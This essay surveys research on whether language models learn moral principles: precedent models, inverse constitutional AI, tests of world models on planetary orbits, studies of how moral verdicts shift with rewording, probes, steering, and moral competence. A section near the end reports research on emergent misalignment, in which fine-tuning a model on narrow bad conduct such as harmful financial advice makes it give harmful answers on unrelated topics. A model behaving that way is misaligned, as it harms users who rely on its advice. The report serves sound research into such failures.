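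Suppose a boy wants to stay up late. He has finished his homework, which counts in favour, but he has school tomorrow, which counts against. His mother lets him stay up because he has finished his homework. On Horty's model of precedent, this decision implies that finished homework outweighs school the next day. If the same facts hold on another evening and it is also his birthday, which is a further reason in favour, a robot that follows this precedent has to let him stay up. If he instead has a cold, which is a further reason against, the precedent does not settle the matter, because nobody has yet decided whether finished homework outweighs both school and a cold. Whoever decides this adds a new priority, which must not contradict the earlier ones.

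In this way, many people can build a body of norms without first agreeing on a general principle. Particularists may like this, since each decision responds to one case and leaves room for judgment about the next. But each decision has consequences for other cases with the same factors. Someone also has to identify the factors and which side each one favours.

The comparison with law fits morality less well. A court's decision can help make later acts legal or illegal, and a parent can similarly create a rule about bedtime. But no parent can make cruelty permissible by allowing it once, so moral precedents can at best be evidence of what is right. If a household's early decisions are mistaken, the robot will consistently extend the mistakes to new cases.

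### Written principles from preferences

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers. These choices do not include reasons. In *Constitutional AI*, an alternative method, developers write down principles that guide the training. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from people's choices and looks for a short list of principles, or "constitution", from which a language model can reconstruct those choices.

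A language model reads pairs of answers and proposes principles that would explain why somebody preferred one answer in each pair. The program groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests these against the data, and discards those that fit poorly. The remaining principles form a constitution. The measure of success is the percentage of the original choices that a model reproduces when it follows this constitution.

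With real preferences, nobody knows whether the extracted principle is the one people used. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) therefore includes tests on artificial data, where the researchers choose the principle behind the preferences and can check whether the method recovers it.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) questions how much these constitutions explain, because a list of principles does not determine a decision when the principles conflict. If one principle favours the more accurate answer and another the shorter one, something else must decide between them, which is Ross's problem again. When a language model applies the constitution, it resolves such conflicts in its own way, and readers cannot see how.

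Clifford and colleagues measured the effect with six language models and three sets of preferences. They applied the same constitutions in two ways, by giving them to a language model and by taking an equally weighted vote among the principles. The two methods chose the same answer only 73.4 per cent of the time. The language model reproduced 64.5 per cent of people's choices and the vote reproduced 60.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

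The researchers then filtered out weak principles early and rewrote doubtful ones using examples on which those principles had failed. This raised the vote to 64.6 per cent, close to the language model's 65.5. Part of the language model's earlier lead had therefore come from compensating for bad principles. Even with the better principles, the two methods disagreed on about a fifth of the choices.

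They also tried *decision trees*, which ask about one principle after another, and proved that the length of a readable rule depends heavily on its form. If 31 principles have a fixed order of priority and the first that applies decides, a tree needs only 63 endpoints. If each principle has an equal vote, any tree that always gives the right result needs at least 2¹⁵ (32,768) endpoints, even though the rule can be stated in English as "follow the majority". A learner that looks for small trees will therefore favour priorities over weighing, whichever people use.

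Other researchers find the principles in different ways. Clifford and colleagues mention that Movva and colleagues use sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into distinct features, and that Kingslin and colleagues use simulated personas that debate the principles. Clifford and colleagues found that different models could extract constitutions with different meanings from the same data and reconstruct the choices about equally well, so the preferences did not single out one set of principles.

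In these methods, a language model proposes both the features and the principles, so no ethicist has to choose them. But the model has already learned from a great deal of human writing, and its principles can use evaluative words such as "respectful" or "harmful". To apply such a principle, a model has to classify answers as more or less respectful, for example. When two models both considered the same principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured between 72 and 73 per cent of the time. A single model gave the same result on 80.5 per cent of repeated trials. The models were mostly small or older ones, and stronger models might agree more often. Even so, "prefer the more respectful answer" is only part of the rule, because the rest depends on what the model applying it treats as respectful.

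## What language models have learned about moral connections

A large language model will give a moral verdict on almost any situation, but nobody can directly read the rule it uses. The four marks of a law-like principle suggest how to test whether the model has learned one anyway. We can give it new cases, change a fact that matters, change one that doesn't, and look for the features that produce its verdicts. Delphi did fairly well on new cases, but a network can predict new cases almost perfectly without having learned the law behind them, and physics offers a clear example because we know the law there.

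### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This let him predict where a planet would be, but not explain why it moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from his laws of motion and the law of gravitation:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

F is the force between the planet and the sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

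Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the Newtonian laws that explain them. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

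They then trained the network further on examples of the true gravitational force and had it predict the force in other cases. A separate program searched for the formula that best described these predictions. The researchers repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
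| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

None of them resembles Newton's law, and three leave out distance. When the researchers gave a very simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so neither the search program nor a lack of data caused the failure.

Their more general test measures a network's inductive bias. They made 100 small datasets in which the right answer depended only on masses, relative positions and relative velocities, trained the network on each, and examined its answers for new orbits. A learner that relied on these quantities would give similar answers for orbits where the quantities were similar. This network often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for similar ones.

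Networks trained on the board game Othello nearly always chose legal moves. But when researchers trained one of them to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal next moves unchanged. It had kept only as much information as its original task required. Similarly, a network trained on moral verdicts might treat a theft and a betrayal alike because both are labeled "wrong", and lose the information about what makes each of them wrong.

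Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the true force at ten of them, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to fill in the other 440. Most of the estimates were poor, even though the models had learned from a great deal of text about physics. Newer models may do better.

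The result does not show that transformers cannot represent Newtonian forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to the way the first network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, and the network never properly learned which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use:

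| Past positions available | Fit for the force (R²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

The network given a long history of positions represented ellipses, as Kepler did, while the one given only two positions represented forces. Two positions are enough to work out the next one under Newton's laws. The network with the longer history predicted more accurately, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the one further from Newton's law.

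The same could happen with moral verdicts, and it would be harder to detect. Vafa and colleagues knew which quantities determine the force and could compare each formula with the true one. To run their test on morality, we would first have to say which features determine whether an act is wrong, and moral philosophers disagree about that.

### Changing a fact that may matter

The same difficulty arises when researchers change one fact in a moral case to see whether the verdict changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with 22 language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 70B. They started from 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one of them, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers then wrote up to three variations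 of each dilemma:

- The *consequentialist* variation spells out the good that breaking the rule would do.
- The *emotional* variation describes the victims' suffering vividly.
- The *relational* variation replaces a stranger with somebody close, such as a member of the agent's family.

Each model received every version 60 times, with three wordings of the question, both orders of the two actions, and ten repetitions of each combination. Averaging the answers removes most of the effect of wording and order.

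In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models mostly followed the rule. Nearly all of them became more willing to break it in the variations, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The models that were initially strictest shifted about as much as the others. On average, the consequentialist variation had the largest effect.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People's answers shifted by 12.2 points for the relational variation, 10.5 for the emotional and 8.3 for the consequentialist, a different order from the models'. Agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not reliably predict whether a model would shift as they did. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B on only 35 per cent, but OpenHermes's shifts were closer to people's for the consequentialist and emotional variations.

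Small changes to a case move these models' answers in a regular direction, so the models have clearly learned more than a list of verdicts. It is less clear whether their answers move for good reasons. The researchers kept the outcomes of each action fixed and changed only how prominent they were. If the original description already implied that the hostages would suffer, a vivid account of their screams adds no morally relevant fact, and a model that changes its answer seems to be responding to an irrelevant detail. One could reply that the longer description removes some doubt about what will happen. The relational variation does change a fact, namely whose family the hostages belong to, but utilitarians will say that this makes no moral difference, while people who believe in special duties to relatives will say that it does. We therefore need a view about which bridge principles are true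 before we can score the models.

### Changing what should not matter

People can more easily agree on which changes to a case should not affect the verdict. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts about personal conflicts from the Reddit forum that had also supplied some of Delphi's situations. They used posts from early 2025 to reduce the chance that the models had been trained on them. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. The models could also decline to give a verdict.

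Changes such as a different time of day or an extra irrelevant sentence altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. That is about the rate expected by chance, because the verdict also changed in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when the models judged the same post again. By this measure, the models are fairly good at ignoring details like the day of the week.

Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent of the verdicts. The new versions either removed the forum's jargon from the first-person account or described the narrator in the third person. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts of all kinds and judged that every one preserved the central conflict. It seems unlikely that a quarter of the verdicts ought to depend on point of view, although it can suggest something about the facts, such as that the narrator feels guilty.

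Other additions changed verdicts in a predictable direction. When the narrator reported that most people had sided against them, the models blamed the narrator more. Such a report may be evidence that the act was wrong, but it doesn't make the act wrong.

The instructions had the largest effect. When the researchers varied where the instructions stood in the prompt and whether the explanation came before or after the verdict, the models reached the same verdict only 67.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers added a third format, the story without any instructions, all three verdicts matched in 35.7 per cent of cases. That last figure probably exaggerates the instability, because another model had to sort the free-form answers into the five categories, and two people who sorted 100 of them agreed on only 66.1 per cent.

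*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a different kind of test. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases rather than give verdicts. They then asked again after adding distractions, such as an emotional story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated earlier conversation.

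A program compared the two lists by turning each into a long series of numbers and measuring how closely the two series point in the same direction. A score of 1 means the directions are identical. Lists for unrelated cases scored 0.61 on average, while lists for the same case with and without distractions scored between 0.80 and 0.86. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed similar. Scores for a much smaller and older model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, fell to about the level of unrelated cases under several kinds of distraction, so the measure can detect failures.

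Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list for every version of a case. Checking that these lists are more similar than lists for unrelated cases is also a weak test, since a list could lose one decisive consideration and still pass easily.

The two studies are compatible. A model may recognize the same considerations each time a story is rephrased and still weigh them differently, which would be a failure at the step that Ross left to judgment. The results may also differ partly because Kilov and colleagues tested a later generation of models.

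### Do the principles that models cite predict their verdicts?

Language models readily explain their moral verdicts, often by citing principles. But an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot have caused it. A better test of whether a model relies on a principle is whether that principle predicts the model's verdicts on other cases.

Suppose a model says Ann need not keep a promise that Ben obtained by threatening her, because only freely made promises bind. To test whether this principle explains the model's verdicts, we could write 20 new cases involving threats, fraud, hypnosis and ordinary promises, ask someone else to apply the principle to them, and compare the results with the model's own verdicts. Even 18 matches might be weak evidence that it does. If the model judged that breaking the promise was wrong in 18 of the cases, the cruder principle "breaking a promise is always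 wrong" would also match 18 times. The cited principle has to match the model's verdicts better than rival principles do, especially in the cases where they disagree.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) observes that a model can produce plausible justifications without keeping to any set of principles, and sets out a test for this. The test fixes one ethical school of thought, presents closely related cases, and uses logic to look for contradictions among the model's answers. This avoids having to decide which school is right.

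Another way to compare values with decisions is to name the values in the question. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models chose between two actions in everyday dilemmas, then chose again after the prompt named the values behind each action. Models with more training to follow human preferences generally kept their first choice more often, although Llama 3 8B was an exception. Within the Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, larger models were usually more consistent. The results show that naming a value often leaves the decision unchanged. They are weaker evidence that the value produced the decision, because the researchers supplied the values and the models did not have to cite them.

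Conflicting principles predict a verdict only if something ranks or weighs them. A ranking has to be transitive, so a model that puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience should also put honesty above obedience. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses transitivity as a test of moral competence. For example, seven values form 21 pairs, which allow 2,097,152 possible patterns of choices. Only 5,040 of these correspond to a ranking, so a model that chose at random would produce one about once in 416 attempts. But someone who sensibly weighs values differently in different situations could also fail the test, so a failure would be evidence against a fixed ranking but wouldn't show that the model lacks principles.

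### What a probe can and cannot show

While a language model processes a text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "wrong", for example, if the total is above a threshold. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain information about that property. Guarini looked for similar information in the hidden units of his small networks.

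A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. Imagine a network that stores two numbers about each act: *p* is 1 if the act breaks a promise, and *s* is 1 if it takes place on a Saturday. The network gives the verdict "wrong" whenever

2*p* − 1 > 0

A probe can read the day from *s* without error, but the day plays no part in the verdict. Changing *s* leaves the verdict the same, while changing *p* reverses it. Even a probe for wrongness could mislead us. If all the broken promises in its training cases, and nothing else, happened on Saturdays, it could predict the network's verdicts in those cases perfectly by reading *s*. Vafa and colleagues make the same objection to probes in general, arguing that when several descriptions of a situation are all readable from the activations, a probe cannot show which one the model uses.

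Researchers therefore also alter the activations and see what happens to the answer. In *steering*, they add a direction v to the activations h with some strength α:

h′ = h + αv

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method to test whether directions associated with kinds of moral concern play a causal role. Sauter and Schirmer report that steering can make a model's choices more or less sensitive to the context of a dilemma.

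A direction that works for reading a model's activations may not work for steering the model. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports that the direction found by a probe for motives "proved unusable as an intervention". Another direction, obtained by subtracting average activations for one motive from those for another, had specific effects at low strength, but at twice that strength it also changed answers about other motives. This is a further reason for caution about steering, since a strong enough intervention can change an answer through a process the model does not normally use.

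### A general system for evaluation

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) used interventions to test whether models have separate machinery for moral judgment. They studied 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models. They used 227 pairs of short phrases, with the phrases in each pair differing in one respect. In 80 pairs the difference was moral, such as comforting a crying child versus mocking one. In 107 it concerned prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence, and the other 40 did not involve anyone's conduct. Five people who did not know the study's purpose checked the categories.

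The researchers concentrated on *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. To measure what a head contributes, they proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They ran the model on the better phrase and recorded the head's output.
2. They ran it on the worse phrase, but replaced the head's output with the recorded one.
3. They measured how far this moved the model's answer towards the one for the better phrase.

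In each model, an earlier search had picked out ten heads that influenced moral verdicts. Liga and colleagues calculated these heads' share of the total effect of all heads. When the prompt contained the word "morally", the share was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence (a ratio of 1.00). Without that word, the ratio was 0.90. The same heads influence both moral verdicts, such as those about theft, and non-moral ones, such as those about rude remarks.

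The models depend on these heads, since removing them reduced the preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter. In 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a widely used collection of moral test cases, removing the ten heads eliminated 37 to 39 per cent of the difference in how the models treated acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads.

The models can also identify which kind of standard applies. When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models' answers matched those of human raters on 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts. The researchers then removed the direction associated with morality from the activations of eight of the smaller models. In seven of these, the preference for the morally better phrase fell by only 2 to 11 per cent. So the information that a question is moral is easy to find in the activations but has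 little effect on which phrase the models prefer.

These results are evidence against the models relying on a list of moral verdicts, since the same components work across many unrelated phrases. They are weaker evidence that the models have learned a bridge principle. The ten heads also respond when something good or bad happens to a person without anyone having done anything, so they seem to handle good and bad in general. "Mocking" also already suggests a negative evaluation, so a model could get many of the pairs right by associating negative words with negative verdicts. To find a connection between promises and wrongness, researchers would have to alter the model's representation of a non-normative fact, such as whether Ann made a promise, and check that its verdict changed in the right cases.

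Even that experiment would not fully establish the fourth mark. It would show that information about the promise causes the model's verdict, but no intervention on a network can show whether the broken promise makes Ann's act wrong, because that is a question about her act.

### Bad conduct that spreads

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. When the examples all show one narrow kind of bad conduct, the model sometimes starts behaving badly in unrelated situations too, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For instance, a model fine-tuned on bad financial advice might start giving harmful answers about friendship. Since no example mentioned friendship, the model must have connected the two somehow.

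Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied how this happens. The misalignment spread broadly but unevenly, and the model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how badly it would later do on particular questions. Fine-tuning also shifted activations in similar directions for the training examples and for unrelated test questions. The researchers tried different training schedules for one of the narrow datasets, hoping the model would learn the examples equally well without becoming misaligned more broadly, but none clearly succeeded.

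A general representation of good and bad would explain much of this. Liga and colleagues found a direction that moved moral, prudential and purely descriptive evaluations alike in all 14 of their models. If a model has such a direction, shifting along it may be an easier way to fit the new examples than learning a rule about financial advice alone. The bad conduct would then spread to other behavior represented along that direction.

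But a model could group bad acts together without any principle about what makes them bad. It might have learned from its training text that people condemn fraud, cruelty and insults in similar words. The spread shows that the model treats these acts as alike, but a bridge principle would also have to connect them with a non-normative feature such as causing pain.

The two explanations predict different patterns. Suppose we fine-tuned one model to approve of broken promises that harm nobody, like Frank's failure to visit the grave, and another to approve of harmful acts that break no promise. If the models used separate principles about promises and harm, the first should become more tolerant mainly of other broken promises, and the second mainly of other harms. If they relied on one general direction from good to bad, both should become more tolerant of nearly everything. The uneven spread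 that Zhang and colleagues found fits either explanation, because a general tendency could also affect some questions more than others.

### Moral performance and moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proposes a distinction that helps to sort this evidence. As *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarizes it, moral *performance* is giving morally acceptable answers, and moral *competence* is the capacity to give them for morally appropriate reasons. Carl, who drives Ben because he promised to, has moral competence. Someone who does the same only because other people do might perform identically without that competence.

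Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for competence. The first is the *facsimile problem*, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. The second is that moral decisions depend on many interacting considerations, some of them non-moral. The third is pluralism, because people with different moral outlooks use the same models. The researchers call for both confirmatory tests and adversarial tests designed to expose imitation. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, they think competence would be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably on a large scale. That would matter if, for instance, a hospital wanted to use a model to decide who receives an organ transplant.

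Researchers disagree about how far current models fall short. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argued that existing tests are too easy because they present the relevant features neatly. They proposed testing separately whether a model identifies those features, weighs them, connects them with reasons, reaches a coherent judgment, and recognizes when it needs more information. Four of the five researchers later worked on the study with irrelevant distractions, and they present its findings as more optimistic than their earlier ones.

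*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is also optimistic, and argues that recent papers have overstated the models' failures. Leading models wrote marking schemes for the moral analysis of a case, and these included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in schemes written by people. This is good evidence that the models know what people regard as relevant. However, moral discussions in their training text are full of such considerations, so a model that only imitated moral reasoning well would probably list them too.

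Verdicts that change with the point of view or the instructions look like signs of imitation, but a model could also have acquired a principle and apply it unreliably. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance partly because people who know a language still make mistakes when they speak it. People's moral judgments also vary with irrelevant details, and few would conclude that nobody has any moral principles. Still, anyone who defends the models by calling their failures slips needs to identify a pattern that the slips depart from, such as a principle that predicts most of a model's verdicts under many different instructions, and predicts them better than its rivals do.

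There may also be no single principle to find. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. The same model might apply a utilitarian principle fairly consistently after one prompt and a principle about rights after another. Each principle could be law-like within its own range of prompts, and a test that used only one kind of prompt would miss the other principle.
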